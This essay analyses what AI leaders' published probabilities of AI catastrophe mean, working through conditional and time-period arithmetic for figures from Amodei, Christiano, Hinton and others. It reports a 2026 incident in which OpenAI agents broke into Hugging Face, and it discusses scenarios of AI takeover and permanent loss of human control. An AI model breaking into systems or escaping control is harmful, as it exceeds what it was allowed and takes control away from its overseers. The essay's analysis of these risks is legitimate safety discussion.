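Both descriptions can be true and consistent with his earlier figure. Suppose, for illustration, that good odds means a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if people act decisively and carefully, and "deeply unclear" means a 50% chance that they will. A total risk of 25% then requires a 40% risk if they don't, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

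Some of Amodei's critics think he is too hopeful about people acting in time. One critique, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, described his strategy as relying on humanity's history of "pulling through seemingly at the last minute", like Inspector Clouseau. Amodei himself has doubts about governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

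### "25% is too high"

Amodei discussed the number itself that same month with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. Bloomberg released *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) on 10 June and a longer version a week later. In the transcript of a re-uploaded copy, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Chang raises the figure herself, telling him that he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10 to 25% and asking whether something Anthropic built might cause it. The copy is misdated 11 November 2024, a year and a half too early, which would put the exchange before he gave the 25% figure in September 2025.

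Amodei didn't dispute the range or her description of the outcome, though he hoped Anthropic would not be the cause. He said the probability comes from a "very straightforward recipe": the technology, the many countries and companies, and the new companies that would appear if there were a gap to fill. He said about half of Anthropic's work goes into reducing the risk, but "it's never going to be zero".

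Chang pointed out that he wouldn't get on a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. "That's right. 25% is too high," he answered, adding that Anthropic was trying to make the probability "much, much lower". He was agreeing that nobody should accept such a risk, although "25% is too high" sounds like a correction of the estimate when quoted alone.

This is further evidence against reading the figure as residual risk, because he expects safety work to be able to reduce it. It might also seem to be evidence against reading it as an all-things-considered estimate, because if the 10 to 25% already allows for Anthropic's efforts, it is unclear how those same efforts could make it much lower.

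Safety efforts can still lower an all-things-considered estimate, because nobody knows yet how well they will go. Take the person above with a total of 25%, split into 15% and 55%. This person should lower the estimate to 15% on learning that safety efforts have gone as planned, which has a 75% chance of happening, and raise it to 55% on learning that they haven't. The average of the possible later estimates is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 55% = 25%, the same as the current one. This holds for any consistent all-things-considered estimate. Amodei can therefore work towards a lower number, and even think he will probably get one, but he can't expect the number to fall on average. If he does expect that, his 10 to 25% is closer to a no-further-effort risk.

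The transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) includes two other remarks he made in the longer version that at first seem to conflict. Early on, while explaining why people should neither panic nor be complacent, he said it was "getting to be a bigger and bigger risk". About 25 minutes later he said he thought humanity would get through this and that he was "increasingly optimistic". Both can be true if the risk without further effort is growing but he expects people to do even more about it. He didn't say this, though, and he may have been in a better mood when the conversation turned to medicine.

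### The plan itself changed

Amodei's plan for dealing with the risk has changed since he first gave these figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that in 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing AI development, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He compared alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

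His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He now believed that an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

A residual risk estimated in 2023 and one estimated in late 2026 would therefore assume different plans. The earlier plan did not include a slowdown, and he has since concluded that fully addressing the risks requires one.

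"Greatly reduce" would be more informative if Amodei had put a number on it. If it means a fivefold reduction and the total risk is 25%, then a 75% chance that the slowdown happens and developers use it well would imply a risk of 12.5% with it and 62.5% without it. A 25% chance would imply risks of about 6% and 31%. To work out the two risks from the total, a reader would need to know both the size of the reduction and how likely Amodei thinks a well-used slowdown is.

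Amodei was more optimistic about the best case in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them, and that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

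A 25% risk is not "very small", and 10% hardly is. This is the strongest evidence that his percentages do not assume that safety work goes well. Suppose they are all-things-considered estimates and "very small" means 2%. A total of 25% then implies at least a 23% chance that people will not make the right choices, even if catastrophe is certain when they don't. If catastrophe is only 50% likely in that case, the chance of people choosing badly has to be about 48%. For a total of 10%, the low end of his range, the same two figures are about 8% and 17%.

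These calculations assume that his beliefs did not change between the interviews and the essay. If the calculations hold, his 25% is largely a judgement about companies and governments, and someone who agreed with him on every technical question could still reach a very different number by trusting those institutions more or less than he does.

### Does Anthropic lower the total?

Any figure for the world as it is already includes whatever good or harm Anthropic does. Measuring the company's effect requires a second figure, for a world in which nobody had founded it. The two are easy to confuse. When Chang asked Amodei about the danger from Anthropic's own products, Amodei described the sources of the danger as a whole.

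The website that published the transcripts summarises the longer interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, as Amodei reaffirming 10 to 25% and saying that Anthropic's actions lower the probability "more than they raise it". The site's summary of a re-uploaded copy, also called *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), makes the weaker claim that Anthropic's actions lower the probability "but cannot guarantee safety". Both quotations are the site's paraphrases, not Amodei's words. In November, Amodei himself wrote that a company run as he intended could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

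In the interview, he compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but still can't guarantee that its planes will never crash. The comparison leaves out that airline passengers can choose the safe company, whereas a catastrophe caused by any AI company could affect everyone.

Suppose that four AI companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Now somebody founds a fifth company that is ten times safer, with a 0.5% chance. What happens to the total depends on how the others react:

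- if nothing else changes, it rises to 19.0%;
- if the newcomer takes the place of one of the four, it falls to 14.7%;
- if the newcomer's example makes the four others safer, at 4% each, it falls to 15.5%;
- if competition makes the four others hurry, and their risk goes up to 6% each, it rises to 22.3%.

A company can therefore be much safer than its competitors and still make the world more dangerous. To lower the total risk, it has to replace a less safe company or make the others safer.

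Amodei relies on both arguments. His remark about new companies filling the gap makes the replacement argument that, without Anthropic, someone else would be building similar models. His "race to the top" is about improving the other companies. As evidence, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice had persuaded them to join. Once a few had done so, he wrote, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

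He also acknowledged that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is the last case in the list. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. He may be right, but he is judging a world that nobody can observe, and he has perhaps the strongest reasons of anyone to want his judgement to be true. A p(doom) of 25% is no evidence either way, because the figure for a world without Anthropic could be 20% or 35%.

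### Pichai: a high risk that people will respond to

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, distinguished two of the readings without giving a number for either. When Lex Fridman asked him about p(doom) on his podcast in June 2025, Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic. He reasoned that if p(doom) ever became high, all of humanity would share an interest in lowering it and would make more progress against it, and he had a lot of faith in people to do so.

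His underlying risk is close to the risk if no one made any further effort to prevent catastrophe, but he is optimistic about the overall risk once everything is considered. Axios quoted him as optimistic and as calling the underlying risk pretty high, but left out the reasoning that connects the two, so he seems to contradict himself.

Pichai's argument holds only if people notice the rising risk while they can still reduce it, and agree on how. Some support for this came in 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face helped convince Amodei that the industry should slow down. But he also warned that the incident was easy to dismiss, because nobody had been hurt and the economic damage was minimal. If a catastrophe came without much warning, people would have nothing to respond to. The argument may also weaken itself, because fewer people will feel they have to act if everyone is confident that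 humanity will deal with the problem in time.

### Predicting what one can prevent

A lab leader's forecast of AI catastrophe may change what people do about AI. Amodei made this point about his warnings of job losses, telling Chang that he gives them because "that's how we can respond", according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If people respond to such a warning by preventing the harm, the warning turns out to be wrong.

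The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, there is some public forecast that will still be accurate after people have reacted to it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody warns the public, and each percentage point in an announced forecast frightens people into cutting the risk by half a point. An expert who announces 30% lowers the risk to 15%, so the forecast is too high. Announcing 10% lowers the risk only to 25%, so that forecast is too low. Only an announcement of 20% is correct, because it lowers the risk by 10 points, to 20%.

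Forecasts can also increase the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He presumably meant that it is false now but could become true if enough people held it and gave up.

Lab leaders face a further difficulty because they are partly forecasting their own behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do this while still making up their mind. Isaac Levi argued that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that people can't assign probabilities to their options while they are choosing between them. One argument for this concerns betting. If you believe that something is 70% likely, you should be willing to pay up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. Suppose someone offers Amodei a ticket that pays $100 if Anthropic delays its next model. He can guarantee a win by delaying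 the model, so the price he is willing to pay reflects what he intends to do, or what the bet has tempted him to do, rather than how likely he thought a delay was.

Alan Hájek defended the opposite view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). If a bet would interfere with a belief, then betting is a bad way to measure the belief, but the belief can still exist. People also know a lot about themselves. Someone who has ordered the same dish at the same restaurant for ten years can read the menu with an open mind and still be 95% sure they will order it again. And if people had no credences about their own choices, they would have none about anything that depends on those choices, so a person with no P(E) in the formula couldn't work out P(C).

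Hájek seems to have the better argument about ordinary cases, but a lab leader's estimate can still make sense even if Levi is right. Levi's restriction applies only to the options a person is currently choosing between. Amodei doesn't decide what OpenAI, Congress or the Chinese government will do, so he can predict their behaviour as anyone else would. For his own decisions, he could give a separate estimate of the risk under each option. If the risk is 24% when Anthropic delays its next model and 26% when it doesn't, 25% is a good summary. But if the two figures are 10% and 40%, a single number leaves out what matters most about his decision. A single figure is therefore less useful the more a lab leader believes that the lab's choices affect the outcome.

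Someone can give a probability of catastrophe without treating the outcome as fixed. Anna can put the chance of a ruined picnic at 13.5% and then call her friend about the tent, and Ord gave his one in ten in a book meant to persuade people to lower the risk. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that numbers such as p(doom) do treat the outcome as fixed, when it depends on what people choose to do. As a point about probability, this goes too far. Amodei's objection to the cosmic dice is almost the same as Nielsen's, although he has given such numbers himself.

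Nielsen's charge is much more convincing as a criticism of how people use these numbers. Someone who hears "25%" learns whether to worry, but not whether acting would help. In the example with a 75% chance that safety efforts go as planned, the risk could be 15% if they do and 55% if they don't, a difference of 40 percentage points. It could also be 5% and 85%, a difference of 80 points, or 25% either way. A government deciding how much to spend on making those efforts succeed would need to know which of these the speaker believes.

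## Over what period, and do the figures assume that advanced AI is built?

Shane Legg gave his estimate in May 2011, less than a year after co-founding DeepMind, in reply to a questionnaire that a LessWrong member was emailing to AI researchers. The LessWrong member asked for the probability of "negative consequences", defined as human extinction, given "badly done AI". Legg replied that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually, and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between this happening "within a year of something like human level AI" and within a million years. For extinction within that year, he wrote "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

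Lists shorten this to "5–50%", which loses the unusual way Legg measured time. His year starts when someone builds human-level AI, whenever that is, so the range leaves out the chance that nobody builds it. It may also depend on the AI being "badly done", as in the question, though his answer doesn't repeat those words. If he kept that condition and saw a 50% chance that developers would do the job badly, the risk given human-level AI would be half as large, or 2.5 to 25%. (This assumes that well-made AI doesn't kill everyone.)

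Legg's estimate also covers only the first year after human-level AI. Elsewhere in his answers, he guessed that the engineers who understood a human-level system would be the ones to scale it up to something far beyond human ability, and that this might happen very fast or prove impossible. If it took three years, the most dangerous systems would appear after the year he was estimating. His probability of extinction at any time after human-level AI must be at least as high as his one-year figure, and could be much higher.

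Legg also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that no global catastrophe halted progress. Multiplying these by his 5 to 50% risk of extinction within a year of human-level AI gives unconditional estimates. The chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2050 and everyone dies within a year of it is 0.9 × 5% to 0.9 × 50%, or 4.5 to 45%. For human-level AI built by 2028, it is 2.5 to 25%. Both results hold only if the one-year risk is the same whenever the AI arrives, and if Legg's range applies to human-level AI in general, not just to AI that is "badly done".

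### Multiplying by the chance of AGI

The same calculation works for anyone. For a catastrophe C and a date T, and leaving aside catastrophes that happen without AGI,

P(C by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(C by T | AGI by T).

Suppose that several people all give 25% for the last term, the risk if AGI arrives by T. Their unconditional estimates depend on how confident they are that it will:

| P(AGI by T) | P(C by T \| AGI by T) | P(C by T) |
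|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | about 24% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |

A listener who doesn't know whether "25%" is conditional on AGI being built will be wrong by at most about one percentage point in the top row, and by a factor of five in the bottom row.

Lab leaders tend to expect AGI soon enough that they presumably think it very likely someone will build it this century. In a 2023 podcast interview, Legg still gave even odds of AGI by 2028. In the summer of 2025, Hassabis gave about a 50% chance by 2030. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI, his term for something close to AGI, could be as little as one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026) notes that OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate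 AI research within 18 months. If Amodei's 25% is for the century, it makes almost no difference whether he was assuming that AGI is built.

Whether a figure assumes AGI makes more difference over a short period. Hassabis's 2025 forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Someone who shared that forecast and put the risk by 2030 at 25% if AGI had arrived by then would have an unconditional risk of only 12.5%. The ambiguity is therefore small only for leaders who expect AGI well before the end of the period they have in mind, and most of them don't give a period.

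AGI might also arrive near the end of the period. If someone builds it in 2099, a catastrophe has only a year to happen before 2100. P(C by 2100 | AGI by 2100) can therefore be lower than the probability that AGI eventually leads to catastrophe, which is what many people seem to mean when they give a p(doom) "if we build it". The difference is small for those who expect AGI within a few years.

If a catastrophe requires AGI, the estimate of its probability given AGI must be at least as high as the unconditional estimate. Someone who sees a 25% chance of such a catastrophe this century and a 50% chance of AGI in that time must therefore think that AGI, if built, has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. They also can't consistently put the chance of AGI below 25%.

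Very low estimates raise the same question. One LessWrong user, who understood an OpenAI researcher to put the chance of misaligned AGI killing all humans by 2032 at about one in a million, asked which step the researcher found so unlikely: that AGI would arrive by then, that systems much smarter than humans would also arrive, that misaligned systems would take over rather than only cause trouble, or that they would then kill everyone. If all four steps were equally unlikely, each would need a probability of about 3%, because 0.032⁴ is roughly one in a million. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 would have to put the combined probability of the other three steps at about one in 500,000.

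### Hubinger, Musk and Hinton

FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. The estimate has no stated conditions, but his reasoning seems to depend on someone building superintelligence. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low and said he worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself to the point of threatening humanity's existence. If so, his estimate is the chance that such AI is built by 2036 multiplied by the chance that, once built, it kills everyone by then. The second chance is above 12.5% if he thinks such AI is 80% likely by 2036, and above 25% if he thinks it is 40% likely.

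Among the lab leaders, Musk has come closest to giving a comparable number. In March 2025 he gave Senator Cruz a figure of 10 to 20% for the next 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. If he meant "annihilation" literally, his estimate and Hubinger's are for the same outcome and nearly the same deadline, and they roughly agree. Sixteen months later he accepted the same range from Zanny Minton Beddoes, but it had no deadline, so the comparison applies only to the March 2025 estimate.

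Lists of lab leaders' figures also include Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%, often without a period, although he does not lead a lab. Most of the periods attached to his figure came from other people. He gave the range on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, and both NDTV and the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported it as the chance of extinction within three decades. But the exchange that NDTV quotes doesn't include a period. The interviewer asks whether he has changed his mind about an AI apocalypse, and he replies "Not really, 10% to 20%". The thirty years may come from another part of the interview.

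In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson told Hinton that, based on his public comments, he seemed to put the risk of something catastrophic at about 20% in the next 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He also agreed when Thompson narrowed the outcome to AI devouring "all of us". The summary above the transcript attributes the whole estimate to Hinton, including the 20-year period.

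By September 2026 the period was shorter still. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that Hinton, on the BBC's *Newsnight*, called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but said nobody knows how to make a proper one. He was responding to Hubinger's claim about the next ten years, which the article mistakenly attributes to Jacob Coxon. Hinton said he used to think 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A month later, according to 陈's account of an interview with *The Guardian*, he again gave a range of 10 to 20%, this time for extinction over the "coming decades".

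As the period shrank, Hinton may have become more worried, or he may have kept the same estimate of the danger and moved its date forward. If a risk of 10 to 20% over 30 years were spread evenly, only about 3.5 to 7% would fall in the first decade, so 10% within ten years would be a clear increase. But his words fit an unchanged estimate better. The article describes the period as the time until a catastrophe, but "30 to 50 years" is also how far away Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2023 he had once thought smarter-than-human AI was. His number may be the risk from that event, whenever it comes, and not the risk over any number of years.

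In the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), Hinton puts the chance that AI will destroy us at 1%, six weeks after he told *Newsnight* that it would be silly to say 1%. A shorter period could explain the lower number, but the headline doesn't specify a period. A misprint or a change of mind would explain it just as well.

### Christiano's warnings

Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. In a statement published at the time, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. This warning, which Axios quoted, applies only if superintelligence is built before alignment has improved enough, and "expect" suggests only that he puts the probability of losing control above one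 half.

In the statement, Christiano also gave unconditional estimates, which he called all-things-considered, of 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The outcome seems to be what he called "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", since that is the near-term risk he was quantifying. This means permanent disempowerment, with or without mass death, although Chivers (2026) reported it under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

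The conditional warning is compatible with the 15% figure, though it sounds far more alarming. If "expect" means 80%, a 15% chance over three years implies at most a 19% chance that anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment and early enough for the loss of control to happen in that time (0.19 × 80% is about 15%).

Christiano gave figures for two periods, so we can also infer how he thinks the risk changes over time. A steady 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk must be about 6% in each of the second and third years, assuming nothing has gone wrong before then.

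In November Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems would be pursuing goals and running things on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, so this outcome too includes futures with survivors. Asked how high the risk was, he found it hard to say, but put it at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the three-year warning but not the coin-flip estimate.

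A 50% risk is more than three times Christiano's 15% from September. Part of the gap arises because the 50% assumes maximum speed and the 15% does not, but that can't easily explain all of it. If the risk is 50% at full speed and 15% overall, the chance of full speed is at most 30%, and reaches 30% only if every slowdown removes the risk completely. According to Wells, Christiano thinks the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments slowed development sharply. If slowing down leaves a risk of 10%, the chance of full speed falls to one in eight, which is hard to reconcile with his alarm about the industry. His three-year estimate probably rose during the autumn. He told the audience that the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming", and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he was impressed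 by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

The change in Christiano's one-year estimate is less clear. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 16 November, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin's headline gives this as "about 10%". But Christiano was only comparing 10% with 1%, and by ratio any figure above 3.2% is closer to 10%, including his 4% estimate from September.

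In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. We can't combine this figure with his 10% chance of takeover in the formula, with superintelligence in place of AGI, because the 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down and the one-in-three figure assumes they don't. Dividing 10% by one third gives 30%, but this is not his estimate of the risk of takeover once superintelligence exists.

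The one-year risk and the chance of superintelligence within the year must assume the same pace of development. He said the risk at full speed is "significantly more" than 10%. With a one-third chance of superintelligence, the risk given superintelligence is 45% if he meant 15%, and 60% if he meant 20%. If both numbers allow for a slowdown, the result is still more than 30%, because the chance of superintelligence falls below one third. A chance of one quarter, for instance, gives 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. These calculations take the loosely stated 10% at face value and ignore takeovers by weaker systems.

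Christiano also said in Toronto that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. This claim covers a lifetime. The line under Wells's headline reports it as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If AI reduced the share of every other cause proportionally, it would overtake cancer once its own share rose above 20%, since cancer would account for a quarter of the remaining 80%.

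### From a decade to a century

Hubinger's estimate is for a decade and many others are for a century. The usual way to convert one into the other is to assume that the risk stays the same in every decade. If it is p per decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n decades is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

P(catastrophe within n decades) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a risk of 10% per decade, this gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% over a century. Now suppose that all of the danger lies in a single transition to superintelligence, which will be over within the decade. Humanity then either fails or succeeds, and the probability for the century is still 10%. There are many possibilities in between:

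| What happens after a decade with a 10% risk | Risk over the century |
|---|---|
| The transition is over and the danger with it | 10% |
| The transition is over, and each later decade has a risk of 1% | 18% |
| The transition, which has a 25% risk, was 40% likely in the first decade and is 95% likely within the century | 24% |
| The risk per decade is constant, but equally likely to be 0% or 20% | 45% |
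| The risk per decade is constant and known to be 10% | 65% |

In the 45% row, the estimated risk for the first decade is also 10%, the average of 0% and 20%. Surviving that decade is evidence that the true rate is 0%, so the estimated risk for the next decade is lower. A person who is unsure how dangerous the world is should therefore estimate a risk below 65% over a century, even if the danger never changes. In the extreme case, they give a 10% chance that catastrophe is certain in the first decade and a 90% chance that it will never happen, so their estimate for the century is 10%, the same as for a single transition.

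The right model depends on why someone expects a catastrophe. A constant rate suits dangers that are present every year, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus or an AI-assisted attack setting off a war. Getting through 2030 without an engineered pandemic does little to prevent one in 2031, although defences may improve.

The single-transition model fits the classic argument about takeover, in which developers either align the first superintelligent systems or lose control of them for good. Hinton reasoned this way when he told *The Guardian* that if AI takes over, humanity gets no second chance. Christiano's 2023 estimates fit the model only partly, since 7 of the 22 percentage points he gave to a takeover were for smarter AI that the first systems would build. Even so, it would be a mistake to extend his recent estimate of 15% over three years at a constant rate, which would give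 more than 99% over a century.

One objection to the single-transition model is that there may be many transitions. Aligned systems would build more capable successors, other developers would build their own systems, and each new generation could go wrong. Some risk remains after the first success unless the first superintelligent systems can prevent later failures and people let them. The 18% row is a mild version of this.

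Constant rates can also produce very low estimates. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI might kill everyone* noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. The reader thought humans were much hardier than other mammals and guessed 1 in 10 million for the next ten years. This is a reasonable way to estimate the danger from volcanoes or competing species, but as an estimate of AI risk it assumes its conclusion, because the record of mammal extinctions would be the same whether or not anyone was about to build superintelligence. The reader was open to a much higher figure if someone gave good reasons for it.

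Without a period, there is nothing to convert. If Amodei's 25% is spread evenly over the time he has in mind, it could mean any of these:

| Period of the 25% | Risk in the next decade | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25% | 94% |
| 30 years | 9% | 62% |
| 100 years | 3% | 25% |

There is some evidence that Amodei has a transition in mind. In September 2026 he argued that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. This makes sense if the danger is concentrated in a transition that people can prepare for, because a two-year delay would do little more than postpone a danger that stayed the same every year. But he also worries about people misusing AI, and he told Emily Chang that part of the risk comes from the large number of countries and companies involved, which sounds more like a recurring danger.

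If he means a transition and expects powerful AI within a few years, most of his 25% probably falls before 2036, Hubinger's deadline. If he means the whole century, with risk at a steady rate, only about 3 percentage points fall before then. Even if the two men had meant the same outcome, their published figures would not be enough to tell whether Anthropic's chief executive is more worried about the next ten years than the head of its alignment science team.

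## How are these numbers arrived at, and are they worth giving?

A published calculation would settle many of these ambiguities, because whoever wrote it would have to choose an outcome, a time period and a set of assumptions. No lab leader appears to have published one. Amodei's "very straightforward recipe" for his 10 to 25% listed factors but gave no numbers for them.

Yoshua Bengio has revealed a little more about the 20% he gave in 2023. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else or rounded down. For example, the numbers would fit if he thought such an attack would end in catastrophe at most 80% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%).

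The lab leaders all give round numbers, as one would expect from people describing an impression. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher who uses it that way means roughly "I can't rule this out". Someone outside the lab is more likely to take the figure literally and think of an aircraft that crashes on one flight in ten.

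### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a number himself, told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," Axios reported. When an interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between 0 and 100%, adding only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

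In 2025 Hinton told CBS there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking control from humans, which he again called a wild guess. He was more confident that the probability was above 1% and below 99%, and thought nearly all experts could agree on that. Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, also quotes him regretting that he "happened" to agree with Elon Musk. Both men give 10 to 20%, but Hinton's figure is for a takeover, which Musk's doesn't seem to include.

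In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He gave the lower figure of 10 to 20% because other people thought the risk was lower, and he wanted to take into account the opinions of everybody he knew. The higher figure is what forecasters call an independent impression, meaning what a person concludes from the arguments alone. The adjustment for other people's opinions has nothing to do with safety work, and either figure could assume any amount of it.

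Adjusting makes sense if other people may have noticed something you missed, but Hinton's adjustment is large. If the people he knows give 5% on average and his own impression is 50%, he has to give his own opinion only 11 to 33% of the weight to end up between 10 and 20%.

Which of the two figures people see depends on who is quoting him. Axios gives only the lower one, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives only the higher one. The website is for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

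Amodei, Musk and Mann have not said which kind of figure they gave. An interviewer who asks for "your" number seems to want an independent impression, but the head of a company may prefer to give a number that colleagues and officials won't find eccentric.

The difference matters most to anyone who combines several people's figures. Suppose three lab leaders have independent impressions of 2%, 50% and 50%:

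- the first publishes 2%;
- the second averages that with an impression of 50% and publishes 26%;
- the third averages both published figures with an impression of 50%, and also publishes 26%.

A journalist who averages the published figures gets 18%, but the average of the three impressions is 34%. The first leader's opinion has two thirds of the weight in the journalist's average only because that leader spoke first. Real lab leaders also hear each other's numbers, so the fact that Musk, Hinton and Amodei all gave figures between 10 and 25% is weaker evidence than it would be if each had worked alone.

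### What a range can mean

Amodei's "10 to 25%" could express doubt about the right number. On the standard theory of credence, he would still have a single number in the end. If he thinks every value between 10 and 25% is equally likely to be right, his credence is the average, 17.5%. Some philosophers think a credence can itself be a range. A person with a credence of 10 to 25% would pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 after a catastrophe, would sell the same ticket for $25 or more, and would refuse to trade at any price in between. (The catastrophe has to be one that leaves somebody around to pay.)

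The two ends could also belong to different outcomes or different assumptions about safety work:

| What the range expresses | 10% is | 25% is | Unconditional probability of a broad catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the number | the lowest plausible value | the highest plausible value | 17.5%, if all values between are equally likely |
| Two outcomes | the risk of extinction | the risk of any broad catastrophe | 25% |
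| Two conditions | the risk if safety efforts go as planned | the risk if they don't | about 14%, if they are 75% likely to go as planned |

In October 2023, Amodei gave his range for a single outcome, and the reported sentence contains no conditions, so the range is most naturally read as doubt about the number. The same is true of Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and Musk's "20% likely, maybe 10%", in which Musk seems to revise his estimate mid-sentence. Mann was probably just setting an upper limit with his 0 to 10%, since the zero can hardly mean that he might consider disaster impossible.

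Very wide ranges are close to a refusal to answer. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, appears in lists at 10 to 90%. *If Anyone Builds It* includes the exchange from 2023. The interviewer admitted to not having spent much time pinning down a number and guessed that it was above 10% and below 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give that range too, which ruled out little more than near-certainty in either direction.

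### Leaders who give no number

Altman's public remarks on the risk go back to 2015, the year Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* gives for his prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark was at least partly a joke, according to Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, so it should not be read as a probability above 50%. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

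Altman used the phrase "big enough to take seriously" in an October 2025 podcast, MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, with Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer. In July 2026, he called the odds "very low" and added that anyone willing to give an exact number must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future, TMZ reported. In September, when a journalist asked him whether there was a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026).

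These remarks are compatible, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is very low but still high enough to take seriously. But "very low" is also a rough estimate, and it is hard to see how Altman could know the risk is very low if nobody can estimate it at all. If he believes what he told Shontell about OpenAI never having taken a 10% risk, he must put the chance of the company causing extinction by the end of the decade below 10%. He could be much more pessimistic about other companies and later decades.

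Hassabis's "worth researching really carefully" also comes from a February 2024 podcast. In July 2025 he told Lex Fridman that he had no p(doom) because a number would imply a precision that isn't there. He added that the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible. Lila Ibrahim, another Google DeepMind executive, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

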